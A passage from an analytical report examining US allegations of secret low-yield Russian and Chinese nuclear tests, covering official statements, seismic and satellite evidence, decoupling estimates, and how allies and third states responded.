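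Three officials from other parts of the government took the stage after him. Tim Morrison of the NSC said Ashley had been clear that Russia had taken actions contrary to its own statements about what the treaty required. Thomas DiNanno of the State Department said Russia was probably engaged in "that sort of testing". Gordon asked them to clear up the confusion, and Morrison replied that he meant "actions - not preparations, actions". He would not describe the actions because the information was classified.

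After two weeks of questions from reporters, the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a short text, *DIA Statement on Lt. Gen. Ashley's Remarks at Hudson Institute* (2019), which contained the firmest wording so far.

| Date and speaker | Words used | What they claim |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May, Ashley, prepared remarks | "probably is not adhering" | A breach is likely |
| 29 May, Ashley, under questioning | "I believe they have the capability" | Russia could test |
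| 29 May, DiNanno | "probably engaged in that sort of testing" | Tests are likely |
| 29 May, Morrison | "actions - not preparations, actions" | Russia did something, of an unstated kind |
| 13 June, DIA | "has conducted nuclear weapons tests that have created nuclear yield" | Tests took place |

By June, "assessed" had replaced "probably." Because "assessed" does not indicate likelihood, a reader could not tell whether the agencies had become more certain or somebody had left out the qualifier.

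The agency's June text is also odd because it calls Russia's actions "inconsistent with the commitments undertaken by the United States, the United Kingdom, and France" but does not mention Russia's own commitments. Morrison had accused Russia of acting against its own statements, which is a more serious charge than failing to meet a standard that three other countries have set for themselves.

### What stayed secret

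The U.S. government did not disclose when the tests took place, how many there were, how large they were or what type of evidence it had. *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (Kimball, 2019) also points out that the June statement includes no confidence level, and suggests that new political appointees may have reinterpreted old intelligence.

Without the dates of Russia's tests, nobody outside the government can tell how the June statement fits with what the State Department told Congress in 2015. In December of that year, Rose Gottemoeller, then the department's senior arms control official, testified that North Korea was the only state to have tested with a nuclear yield "within this century". Her testimony and the June statement could both be true if Russia's tests took place in the late 1990s or after 2015. If they took place in between, the government either learned something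 new about those years or changed its mind about what it already knew.

The type of evidence matters because of what went wrong in 1997. Michael Krepon, an arms control scholar, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *The CTBT Takes Another Hit* (2019) that extremely low-yield experiments are very unlikely to produce a seismic signal. He presumed that the assessment rested on sources and methods the government could not reveal, which left outsiders to trust its judgement. He was reluctant to do so, writing, "This may be true, but I have my doubts."

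Krepon's doubts came partly from the history of such accusations. During the Cold War, American officials had accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests, but measurements that the two countries later took at each other's test sites did not support the accusation. By 1997, Sykes had counted five small earthquakes on or near Novaya Zemlya since 1986, and Defense Department officials had treated at least four of them as suspicious or ambiguous.

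Most of these errors were misreadings of seismic data, which probably played little part in the 2019 claim. But analysts in 1997 also inferred a test from preparations that looked like those for earlier tests. If the 2019 assessment rested on the layout of the facilities and the movement of equipment, it could have been wrong for the same reason. An intercepted report of a chain reaction, or a well-placed informant, would be much stronger evidence. Ashley's only hint about the basis for the claim was his remark on how the facilities were set up, which suggests the weaker kind of evidence, though he was speaking without preparation and avoiding secrets.

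Officials may have had good reason to withhold the dates and yields, since releasing them could have exposed an informant. Russia would probably have learned little from a confidence level or from being told whether the intelligence was new. Those details would have helped other governments judge how seriously to take the claim, though they would not have proved it.

Commentators also disagreed about who shared the judgement. The June statement attributed it to "the U.S. government, including the Intelligence Community". Krepon read this as a community-wide assessment, contrary to a report in *Time* magazine. Kimball thought it left open whether the assessment was joint or only the view of the DIA and the NSC staff. On the day of the speech, Exchange Monitor quoted the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis as saying that people in US intelligence had been arguing for more than two decades that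 Russia was conducting such tests.

Lewis's remark is evidence that the Trump administration did not make up the allegation. It also suggests that earlier administrations had heard the argument but had not adopted it in public.

### Had Russia accepted zero yield?

One part of the case did not depend on secrets, and anyone can check it against what Russian officials have said. At the Hudson event, Daryl Kimball asked Ashley whether he meant that Russia did not share the American view of what the treaty prohibits. Ashley replied that, as he understood it, Russia had "not affirmed the language of zero yield".

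In a 2011 fact sheet that Kimball quotes, the State Department itself wrote that all the parties had accepted the zero-yield reading from the start. A companion paper explained that some governments prefer to speak of a ban with "no threshold", and that the different expressions all mean the same thing.

Russian statements support the department's reading. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov endorsed a ban "whatever the yield" in *The Nuclear Test Ban* (The Diplomat, 2017), which he wrote with Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO. When Kimball asked Ashley about this essay, Ashley said he had not read it. In 2009, President Medvedev said that under the ban Russia could use only computer simulations to check its weapons. He cannot have meant this literally, because Russia also carries out subcritical experiments. His statement is therefore weak evidence of how Russian lawyers read the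 treaty.

The most specific evidence dates from 2000, when the Russian parliament was considering ratification. According to Kimball, officials made clear then that the treaty bans "hydronuclear experiments" no matter how much energy they release. These are tests with a very small nuclear yield, the kind that the United States later accused Russia of conducting.

Ashley had a better argument in his prepared remarks. He said that Russia and China had watered down a joint statement by the five recognised nuclear powers that would have affirmed "a uniform understanding of zero-yield testing". If so, Russia avoided wording it could easily have accepted, which is some reason for suspicion. But Ashley did not describe the drafts or Russia's objections, and a government may also resist a rival's wording for reasons unrelated to secret tests. Russia may not have endorsed that phrase in the joint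 statement, but the broader claim that it had never accepted the standard is incorrect.

Morrison told the Hudson audience that if Russia agreed with the American reading of the treaty, its conduct raised questions about compliance, but if it thought the treaty left some latitude, it might believe it was complying. Russia would be cheating in the first case, while in the second the two countries would disagree about the text, and officials could try to settle the disagreement by talking. When Gordon asked whether the administration had raised its concerns with Moscow or proposed any transparency measures, Morrison said he would not conduct diplomacy in public.

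Heinrichs argued that Russia's words hardly mattered. If the DIA had assessed that Russia was acting inconsistently with zero yield, she said, she could deduce that Russia did not share the American understanding. Heritage Foundation's *Russia Likely Conducting Low-Yield Nuclear-Weapons Tests, Intel Chief Says* (2019) makes the same inference from Ashley's speech. But a government can accept a rule and secretly break it. The inference also relies on the secret assessment, so it gives anyone who doubts the assessment no separate reason to believe it.

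### Denials and motives

Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called the accusation "a crude provocation" and noted that the United States had not ratified the treaty. On 12 June, the day before the DIA's second statement, Ryabkov said Russia was acting "in full and absolute accordance" with the treaty and its own moratorium. These denials are weak evidence either way, because a government that had broken the treaty would also deny it. Morrison pointed out that Russia had also claimed to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States was about to leave over a Russian missile.

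Critics of the accusation asked who would benefit from it. In March, two months before the speech, four Republican senators had asked President Trump in a letter whether he would consider "un-signing" the CTBT. His national security adviser, John Bolton, had favoured doing so in 2002. Kimball thought the accusation might lead to another American withdrawal from an arms control agreement. Krepon found a think tank a strange venue for the charge, since the State Department's compliance report, published only in April, had contained no such finding.

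Some who accepted the claim drew the conclusion the critics feared. The Heritage commentary argues that the United States would have "a lot to gain" from very small nuclear tests, which could check its computer codes and train its weapons staff. Morrison asked why the United States should keep to a standard that Russia and China did not. James Anderson, the Pentagon official on the panel, was more cautious. He had complete confidence in the arsenal without testing but did not rule out reconsidering.

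These motives help explain why officials made the accusation in public, and perhaps why they chose that moment. But they are poor evidence about what happened at Novaya Zemlya, because officials who want to leave a treaty have reason to publicise a violation whether the evidence for it is strong or weak.

The claim's defenders could also point to a 2009 congressional commission on nuclear strategy, which had split over whether Russia was complying with the treaty. Its Republican members, citing earlier intelligence assessments, argued that Russia was not, and the Democratic members did not endorse that section. All twelve agreed that the United States should seek clarification of what the treaty bans. The Heritage commentary cites the commission as a precedent, but the support came from only half of the panel, and those members relied on intelligence that the public could not see either.

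There was also disagreement about whether Russia had much to gain from testing. Ashley said that Russia's approach to testing had helped it develop new warhead designs. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told *The New York Times* that he doubted this. He thought any very small tests would more likely serve safety and reliability, and said, "I don't think it's militarily significant." His view weakens the case for alarm more than the case that Russia tested, because safety and reliability are also reasons to test.

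### What became of the claim

The allegation entered the official record in August 2019, when the State Department issued a new edition of its compliance report. According to Kimball, the department simply repeated the DIA's statement of 13 June. This gave outsiders nothing further to check, but it made the claim harder to dismiss as one agency's opinion, because the report states the position of the whole US government.

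In the 2025 edition, the department called the tests "supercritical". This is clearer than the earlier "nuclear yield", since even a permitted subcritical experiment splits some atoms and releases a little nuclear energy. But six years after Ashley's speech, the public text still gave no details of the tests, and it listed Russia's testing only under "concerns".

*Leveraging Strength into Peace*, an essay on former arms control official Christopher Ford's website, New Paradigms Forum, states the accusation without the "probably". It recounts that US officials "revealed in 2019" that Russia had "in fact secretly been conducting low yield nuclear tests". Ford may know of classified evidence that justifies the stronger language, but readers without access to it have no new public evidence for dropping the qualifier.

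Morrison's question about unequal restraint came up again in October 2025, when Trump said the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others. According to TASS, Ryabkov replied in April 2026 that Russia was strictly keeping its moratorium but would respond in kind if the United States or anyone else resumed testing.

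## Did releasing more detail settle the accusation against China?

The United States has never publicly dated any of the tests it accuses Russia of conducting. In China's case it eventually released a date, a time to the minute, a magnitude and the name of the station that recorded the tremor. Seismologists outside the government then found a tremor in their own records, but they could not tell what had caused it.

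### From "questions" to an accusation

Officials took almost seven years to release that much. In his May 2019 speech, General Ashley said that China was still using "explosive containment chambers", steel vessels that hold in a small blast, at its test site. Ford (2026), in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, mentions Soviet chambers built for explosions of up to 50 kilograms of TNT equivalent. A chamber like that would suit a permitted subcritical experiment as well as a forbidden one just above the critical point. That June, the Defense Intelligence Agency said outright that Russia had tested, but only that China's activities raised "questions".

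The State Department went a little further in its August 2019 compliance report, writing in a passage Liang quotes that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". The department did not conclude that China had broken the ban, and "tests or experiments" could include subcritical ones.

In the June 2020 edition, the department said that China had kept up a high level of activity at Lop Nur throughout 2019, was digging extensively, and was possibly preparing to use the site all year round. China had also frequently blocked the flow of data from the International Monitoring System stations on its territory. The department said these activities raised "concerns" about China's adherence to zero yield. Ford, who helped to prepare the report, says that officials did not have permission to publish anything more about China, and that a classified annex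 contained additional information. They had drafted the public text before 22 June 2020, the date of the event that the United States later singled out, so the text cannot be based on that event.

Ford thinks this history makes the later accusation more credible. It shows that officials were worried about Lop Nur long before President Trump called for new American tests, so they did not invent the suspicion to justify his order. But the suspicion came from one government, which repeated it several times, partly through the same people. Thomas DiNanno, who made the 2026 accusation, worked for Ford in 2020 and helped prepare that year's report.

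Trump made the announcement on 30 October 2025, just before he met China's president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea. He wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". He did not say which foreign tests he meant. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, later said that the American tests would not involve nuclear explosions, which made it less clear what they were meant to match.

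DiNanno, by then the under secretary of state for arms control, offered an explanation on 6 February 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired the day before. In the official text, the conference's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he says Trump was referring to Russian and Chinese tests that broke their moratoria. He also says the US government was "aware" that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and had used decoupling to hide them, and he dates one test to 22 June 2020. Liang says this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty.

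"Aware" is stronger than "probably" or "assessed" because it presents the tests as fact, with no likelihood or level of confidence. DiNanno also said that the Chinese military hid the explosions because it recognised that they violated its commitments, and that China had been preparing for tests with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons". Seismometers can't record motives or planned yields. Ford infers that the claim about preparations draws on secret intelligence, which is probably right, though officials may also have inferred part of it from activity at the site.

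DiNanno did not give a time of day, a precise location or a yield for the 2020 test, or explain how the government knew about the plans. His wording was also easy to misread, because he said China had conducted tests, "including preparing for" larger ones. The *China Daily* article *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations* (Zhou, 2026) reported a charge that China had already carried out tests in the hundreds of tons, which was not quite what DiNanno had said.

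### Searching with only a date

Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation, replied the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026). He said that the monitoring system had detected no event on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that more detailed analyses had not changed this. The system can generally detect explosions of about 500 tons or more, so his statement was evidence against a large test in solid rock but could not rule out a smaller or muffled one.

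In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared commercial satellite images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant changes. But workers could have prepared a tunnel before March, and a test deep underground need not disturb the surface. China could also have used another part of the large site. Rodgers and Bermudez call their findings inconclusive. They found only a magnitude 4.1 tremor in public earthquake databases, about 200 km away and 10 km deep, and thought it unlikely to be connected.

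Kitov (2026) described a more sensitive search in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*. Routine processing detects events by a sudden rise in energy above the background noise. Kitov instead compared the recordings with those of known earlier events. Two events at nearly the same place produce nearly the same wave pattern at a given station, so a computer can recognize a familiar pattern even when the signal is too weak to stand out from the noise. According to Kitov, this can lower the detection threshold by a factor of about ten.

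Kitov used 76 earlier events as templates and searched an area about 750 km across. He covered 21 to 23 June because news reports had not made clear which time zone the date referred to. The search found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. The treaty organisation's analysts had listed only one event in the area over those days, at 10:38 GMT on 22 June. It seems to be the distant tremor that the CSIS researchers found, and Kitov thought it too strong to mistake for a hidden test. Most of the 30 events occurred during the same part of the day and in places already known for small tremors. He took this as a hint that they came mainly from open-pit mines and other industry.

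Kitov's search does not rule out a test. No analyst has reviewed the 30 events, and the templates came from a catalogue of earthquakes and industrial blasts since 2003, so they included no acknowledged Chinese nuclear test, the last of which was in 1996. An explosion in a tunnel might not have resembled any of them. But his count suggests that about a dozen small events a day may be normal for this region, so finding a tremor there on the day DiNanno named would prove very little.

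### A time and a station

On 17 February, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw gave the exact minute of the alleged explosion. He spoke at the Hudson Institute, where Ashley had accused Russia, and with the same host. In the transcript, *Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026), he says that a "probable explosion" took place "right near" the Lop Nur site at 9:18 GMT. Station PS23, at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, had recorded it at magnitude 2.75.

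The station is about 450 miles (720 km) from the test site, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The signal was tiny compared with that of a full nuclear test. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) notes that the ten tests China conducted at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion, so the weakest of those tests produced roughly 140 times as much ground motion as the recent event.

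Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but a single explosion. He argued that it did not look like an earthquake or a mining blast, in which miners set off many charges in quick succession. Six days later in Geneva, he repeated the case and said it rested on a comparison with past explosions and earthquakes. The Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he called these details newly declassified.

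Once the treaty organisation knew the minute of the alleged test, it found that its network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at about that time. Floyd (2026) announced the finding on 17 February. Both events were far below the level of a 500-ton explosion, and with these data alone "it is not possible to assess the cause". This is consistent with his statement on 6 February that nothing in the data had looked like a nuclear test, because the events were too weak to be identified as anything in particular.

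The two events raise a question about Yeaw's account, because he spoke of "a singular explosion" on 17 February and was still describing a "single fire explosion" in Geneva on the 23rd. Neither the Hudson transcript nor the Associated Press report includes an explanation from him of a second event. The coordinates that Floyd published for the two events are almost 60 km apart, though the true distance may be quite different, since a few faint signals give only a rough location.

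NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, also found a small signal at 9:18 from the Lop Nur region. Its compressional waves were strong relative to its shear waves, as they tend to be after an explosion. In 1997, relatively weak compressional waves had helped to show that the tremor near Novaya Zemlya was an earthquake.

This gives Yeaw's claim some independent support, though less than he suggested. An earthquake sends out strong shear waves in some directions and weak ones in others, so a single station may lie where they are weak. NORSAR said in its 19 February statement, quoted by Liang, that earthquakes can produce similar patterns when the observations come mainly from one good station, and that it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told Brumfiel that he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence" (*U.S. releases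 new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

Yeaw told the Hudson audience that the event's supercritical nature was "pretty obvious from the seismic graphs". This is the least convincing part of his case. A seismometer records ground motion, and a few tons of chemical explosive can move the ground much as a small nuclear device does. Even if the graphs clearly showed an explosion, Yeaw would need other evidence that it was nuclear. The location might help, but NORSAR could not determine it precisely, and people also use chemical explosives at test sites.

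Secret intelligence might supply that further fact. A Japanese reporter asked Yeaw whether the conclusion rested more on circumstantial evidence than on intelligence. Yeaw repeated the time and magnitude and added, "I'll leave it at that." When Michael Gordon of *The Wall Street Journal* asked whether China had carried out tests in the hundreds of tons, Yeaw said he had no more information on them. After three speeches in three weeks, the government had still not given a yield for the 2020 test, details of the other alleged tests, or its grounds for claiming to know China's plans and motives.

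### How much a cavity could hide

A fairly small explosion could produce a magnitude of 2.75 if the device was packed tightly into hard rock. Ford says Yeaw estimated 10 tons for a nuclear explosion or 5 tons for a conventional one, which shakes the ground more for the same energy. Ford dates the estimate to 17 February, but it does not appear in that day's transcript, so Yeaw may have given it elsewhere. Weitz, in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, also gives the 5-ton figure. Dando estimated perhaps tens of tons.

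Lynn Sykes's work on the 1997 tremor allows a crude check. He calculated that an explosion of magnitude 3.25 at Novaya Zemlya would have yielded about 50 tons. A magnitude of 2.75, half a unit lower, means about a third of the ground motion, or about 16 tons if motion is proportional to yield. The rock at the two sites differs, but the result is in the same range.

Decoupling changes the answer a great deal. If a cavity weakens the signal by a factor *D*, the apparent yield is the true yield divided by *D*. With the National Academies' factors of 20 to 40 for hard rock and 70 for salt, the apparent yields in tons of TNT equivalent are:

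| True yield | Rock, *D* = 20 | Rock, *D* = 40 | Salt, *D* = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 15 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| 500 | 25 | 12.5 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 25 | 14.3 |

A 300-ton test in a rock cavity would therefore look like an explosion of about 8 to 15 tons, and one in a salt cavity like an explosion of about 4 tons. Conversely, an apparent yield of 10 tons could come from a 10-ton explosion in solid rock, a 200- to 400-ton explosion in a rock cavity, or a 700-ton explosion in a salt cavity. This is why Yeaw could say the yield was "impossible to tell" while his colleague spoke of preparations for tests in the hundreds of tons.

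The range depends on the geology, which the sources disagree about. Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nur is well suited to decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. Liang notes that China's past tests there were in granite or other rock. The record factor of 70 came from a US test of roughly 400 tons in a salt dome, a thick underground mass of salt. A salt lake at the surface does not guarantee a similar mass beneath the tunnels, so the figures for rock are probably the safer guide.

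They may still be too generous. A spherical cavity muffles an explosion best, and Kitov reports that long, tunnel-shaped cavities reduced the apparent yield of chemical explosions by a factor of only about 5 to 10. With those factors, an apparent 10 tons would mean a true yield of 50 to 100 tons. To make several hundred tons look like 10, China would probably have needed a large rounded chamber.

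Hiding the explosion in a cavity would have taken a lot of digging. According to Kitov, a cavity about 20 metres in radius could hide an explosion of about 1,000 tons. If the required volume is proportional to the yield, a 300-ton explosion would need about 10,000 cubic metres, roughly the volume of four Olympic swimming pools. The extensive excavation at Lop Nur that the State Department mentioned in 2020 would fit such a project, but it would also fit new tunnels for permitted experiments.

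Radioactive gas would be better evidence than rubble. Kitov warns that gas may seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock and reveal an explosion that seismologists had missed. Yeaw did not mention any radioactive traces at the Hudson event. His silence on this does not clear China, since a small, well-sealed test might not leak, and the U.S. government might keep a positive sample secret to protect the method that collected it.

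### Two stories that fit the same record

The public record could look the same whether or not China conducted a nuclear test. If China exploded a 300-ton nuclear device in a rock cavity, Makanchi would have picked up a faint signal, the monitoring network would have been unable to identify it, and satellite pictures might have shown nothing unusual. Several tons of conventional explosive set off in the same region could have left the same evidence, as could a small earthquake that happened to send its waves towards Kazakhstan in a misleading pattern.

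The claim of decoupling makes the accusation harder to disprove. A well-hidden test should produce a weak signal, so a weak signal isn't strong evidence against the accusation. But it isn't strong evidence for the accusation either, since officials could still have said that China had hidden the test successfully if Makanchi had recorded nothing.

The tremor would be much stronger evidence if the United States had known the time of the alleged test before looking for it. By Kitov's count, small events occurred in the whole region about once every two hours on 22 June, so the chance of one falling within any particular minute is less than 1 percent. If an informant or an intercepted message had put a test at 9:18, and analysts then found a tremor at 9:18, coincidence would be a poor explanation. But if they began with a list of tremors and picked one that looked like an explosion, they had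 no independent time to compare it with.

Yeaw did not say which came first. He may have had good reason, since China would look for the source if it learned that someone had supplied the time. The Makanchi reading was much safer to release, because the station belongs to the international network and China already knew it was there. So the administration published evidence that gave China almost nothing new to adapt to, and withheld whatever might show that the explosion was nuclear. In terms of the earlier rule for disclosure, it released the derived facts. Outsiders had records to compare with them, as the rule requires, but the records were too faint to make action much more likely.

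Ford infers from the claims about preparations that the government has more than seismic data, and he finds its case "highly credible". He has spent years on arms control compliance and may know some of what is in the classified annexes. But his endorsement is not independent, because DiNanno and Yeaw both once worked under him and he has favoured small American nuclear tests for years. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear weapons at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Brumfiel that he also takes the claim seriously, citing possible secret intelligence and years of activity at Lop Nur, where satellite images show new housing, larger equipment areas and at least one new tunnel.

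China also had more to learn from testing than the United States. It conducted 45 tests before its moratorium, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, and is now expanding its arsenal quickly. Yeaw argued that countries do not risk testing secretly unless they expect a significant gain. China's potential gain makes a secret test more plausible, but a country with little test data has just as much reason to carry out permitted experiments.

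Any explosion could also have been accidental. Rodgers and Bermudez point out that some American safety tests released far more energy than planned. One of them, Coulomb-C in 1957, unexpectedly yielded 500 tons and forced an evacuation. If a Chinese safety experiment went wrong in this way in 2020, it would still have been a nuclear explosion, but not the deliberate breach that DiNanno described.

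### Denial, pretext and the missing stations

China first responded on 6 February, when its ambassador to the conference, Shen Jian, accused the United States of exaggerating the Chinese nuclear threat but did not directly address the alleged test, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, citing Reuters. He may not have had instructions yet. On 11 February a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that the United States was fabricating pretexts for resuming its own tests. Shen made the same charge on 23 February and said that China had never violated the treaty.

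Some evidence supports the charge that the accusation was a pretext. DiNanno brought up the Chinese test to explain Trump's order, and Yeaw said repeatedly that restraint left the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". On 24 March DiNanno told a Senate committee that officials were still working out how to carry out the order. Zhao told the Associated Press that some American weapons scientists want to resume testing regardless of what other countries do, and an accusation against China helps their case whether or not it is true. But as with Russia in 2019, a motive for making the accusation in public is weak evidence of what happened at the test site.

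A pretext does not fully explain the timing either. If the United States recorded the event in 2020, it is unclear why the State Department still listed China only under "concerns" in 2025. A former senior official said the information had been declassified, according to a CNN report carried by the American broadcaster KRDO. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest a technical reason. Between 2021 and 2023, the US nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, experimented with conventional explosives to learn what concealed tests look like, and the results may have made analysts more confident about the 2020 event. Both explanations are plausible, and either could be true even if the administration also found the disclosure useful.

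In Geneva, Yeaw answered China's denial by arguing that China had made the truth hard to establish. He said it had refused in past talks to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own test site in Nevada. This is a good point, because signals fade with distance and a nearby station would have recorded this one far more clearly. Several stations on different sides of the site could also have fixed the location and measured the shear waves in more than one direction, which would have dealt with NORSAR's main doubt.

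China may have had other reasons to refuse. A country with a smaller arsenal might worry that close monitoring would reveal how it conducts permitted experiments, or what it is building. But China's denial is less persuasive because it refused and because, according to the State Department, it often blocked data. China could still publish any recordings its own stations made at 9:18 GMT on 22 June 2020.

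Floyd drew a different lesson when he addressed the same conference on 23 February. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, Floyd (2026) told the delegates that the network registers extremely small events but cannot confidently determine the origin of everything it detects. The treaty's negotiators had expected this and added consultations and on-site inspections, which cannot formally begin until the treaty is in force. He said better monitoring technology exists, at a cost, and that governments could take voluntary steps in the meantime. Yeaw said only that China and Russia had received cables on the matter and that he hoped for talks with both.

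### The Nevada experiment

The NNSA set off a chemical explosion on 30 September 2026, hoping to get better at detecting the kind of test that the United States accuses China of conducting. According to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026), the agency used P Tunnel, in Area 12 of the Nevada test site, and added radioactive tracers to the explosives. It plans to use the data to check its scientific models and refine the algorithms that identify nuclear explosions.

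In such an experiment, scientists know how much explosive they used and the shape of the cavity around it, so they can use recordings from distant instruments to work out how much the cavity weakened each kind of wave. The tracers show how gas from an explosion moves through the rock, which matters because radioactive gas can distinguish a nuclear test from a chemical explosion when seismic waves can't.

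Analysts could apply what they learn to the 2020 recording from Makanchi. Better models might strengthen or weaken the case that the event was an explosion, though rock in Nevada may not behave like rock at Lop Nur. The models cannot replace data that were never collected, because there were no nearby stations in 2020 and nobody took an air sample. If the agency keeps the improved methods secret so that testers cannot adapt to them, the next accusation may rest on better evidence that outsiders still cannot check.

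## Have allies and third states accepted claims they could not check?

By December 2026, the United States had been accusing Russia of secret nuclear tests for seven years and China directly for ten months. Governments rarely announce that an accusation has persuaded them, so outsiders have to judge by their public actions. A government might endorse the charge, announce that its own intelligence services have reached the same conclusion, vote with the accuser in an international body, impose sanctions, or change its defence or arms control policy.

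A national assessment is the best evidence that a government accepts a claim, because it puts the reputation of the government's own intelligence services at risk. An endorsement may reflect only loyalty to the accuser. Votes are harder to interpret, since diplomats usually vote on texts that raise several issues. Sanctions and policy changes are more telling because they require some sacrifice, but a government may have wanted them anyway.

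A government's silence about an accusation does not show whether it believes the charge. It may keep quiet because it believes the charge but trades heavily with China, because it doubts the charge but depends on American protection, or because it has not looked into the matter.

### Russia's alleged tests, 2019

Within a day of General Ashley's speech, Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, told Reuters in an interview carried by The Moscow Times that media reports would "probably overstate" what Ashley had said. Zerbo understood Ashley to be claiming only that Russia might be able to conduct low-yield tests. The organisation's network had not detected any such tests, and Zerbo was "pretty confident" that it would not miss a militarily significant one.

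Zerbo responded to the weaker of Ashley's two claims, which let him set the charge aside without contradicting the United States. His reading was reasonable at the time, because the Defense Intelligence Agency did not say outright that Russia had tested until two weeks later. But his confidence in the network did not answer the American claim, which concerned explosions far too small for the network to identify.

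Zerbo also complained that the United States was asking Russia to comply with a treaty that the United States was not ready to ratify. This made the accusation awkward to support, even for governments that might have believed it.

No allied government appears to have endorsed the claim in public. Britain and France had an obvious opportunity to do so, because the Defense Intelligence Agency had compared Russia's conduct with their commitments as well as America's. The allies were willing to accuse Russia that summer. On 26 June, NATO's defence ministers discussed how to respond to a Russian missile that the allies had jointly declared illegal six months earlier.

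### China's alleged test, 2026

On 17 February 2026, eleven days after Thomas DiNanno accused China, the Polish Institute of International Affairs noted in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (PISM, 2026) that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the charge. Christopher Yeaw gave the event's time and magnitude that same day, so governments had not yet had a chance to respond to those details. None appears to have confirmed the charge since.

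The institute still thought the American conclusion probably rested on sources that officials trusted, because members of Congress with access to the intelligence had not disputed it. This is weak evidence, since a legislator who doubts a classified assessment may not be free to explain why.

Britain and France supported a different American demand, that a new nuclear deal include China. According to *US says new nuclear deal should include China* (2026), an AFP report published by Citizen Digital, the British ambassador told the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February that arms control talks should focus on China, Russia and the United States. His French colleague called on all nuclear-armed states to reduce the risk of nuclear use. AFP quoted neither of them on the alleged test. Short news reports leave out most of what diplomats say, but if either had backed the accusation, this one would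 probably have included it. By 23 February, the Associated Press reported, American officials had met repeatedly with partners including both countries. Neither side has disclosed what evidence was shared.

Japan had strong reasons to take an interest, because it is China's neighbour and relies on American nuclear protection. Japan and the United States discussed the alleged Chinese test in Washington on 18 February, at a regular meeting on the US nuclear umbrella. The Jiji Press account, *Japan, U.S. Discuss China's Alleged Nuclear Test*, reports that the Japanese side agreed that a new arms control framework should include China and Russia. It does not mention Japan endorsing the charge.

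Osugi (2026), a Japanese specialist, had read the details that Yeaw released and was unconvinced. In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, he found it "not entirely clear" why the United States was so confident when it had announced seismic events but no radioactive traces. He was writing for himself, not for the government.

Osugi also points out that the treaty's protocol leaves the final judgement on whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake to the member states. The treaty organisation supplies data and analysis, so an undecided government that waits for it to settle the question may wait indefinitely. When Floyd called the alleged low-yield tests "the elephant in the room" at the Conference on Disarmament, he told delegates that any nuclear test would be a matter of grave concern, but did not say whether one had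 taken place.

Kazakhstan hosts the station at Makanchi that recorded the tremor. Its government describes the five monitoring stations run by its National Nuclear Center as a practical contribution to verifying the test ban, but it does not appear to have taken a side on what Makanchi recorded. Kazakhstan borders both China and Russia, so it has little to gain from taking one. Others can infer little about the evidence from its silence, because the network's data also go to other member states.

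Russia sided with China. On 18 February, the Kremlin said that neither country had carried out secret nuclear tests and noted that Beijing had denied the charge, according to The Express Tribune's *No secret nuclear tests by Russia or China, Kremlin says* (2026). Russia was accused of the same offence, so its support for China is no better as evidence than its own denial.

### Were governments just afraid of China?

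Fear of offending China may explain some of the silence, but several governments openly criticised it over other nuclear matters in the same year. In July 2026, China fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. The Straits Times' *China missile test raises nuclear proliferation concerns* (2026) reports that Australia joined the United States in voicing alarm about China's nuclear programme the same day. At the Conference on Disarmament in August, several countries signed an American statement criticising the launch. China's ambassador rejected the statement and said that China had given advance notice, according to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026).

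China acknowledged the launch, so those governments could object to it without having to decide whether it had happened. To support the charge about 2020, they would have had to vouch for a claim they could not verify, and they could have been embarrassed if it proved wrong.

American allies also backed an accusation against Iran that spring. At the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States argued that Iran's alleged breaches made it unfit to serve as a vice-president of the meeting. Australia, France, Germany, Britain and the United Arab Emirates supported the objection, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2026). The charge about Lop Nur does not seem to have received any public support, though the comparison is imperfect because offending China is riskier than offending Iran.

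### The non-aligned states

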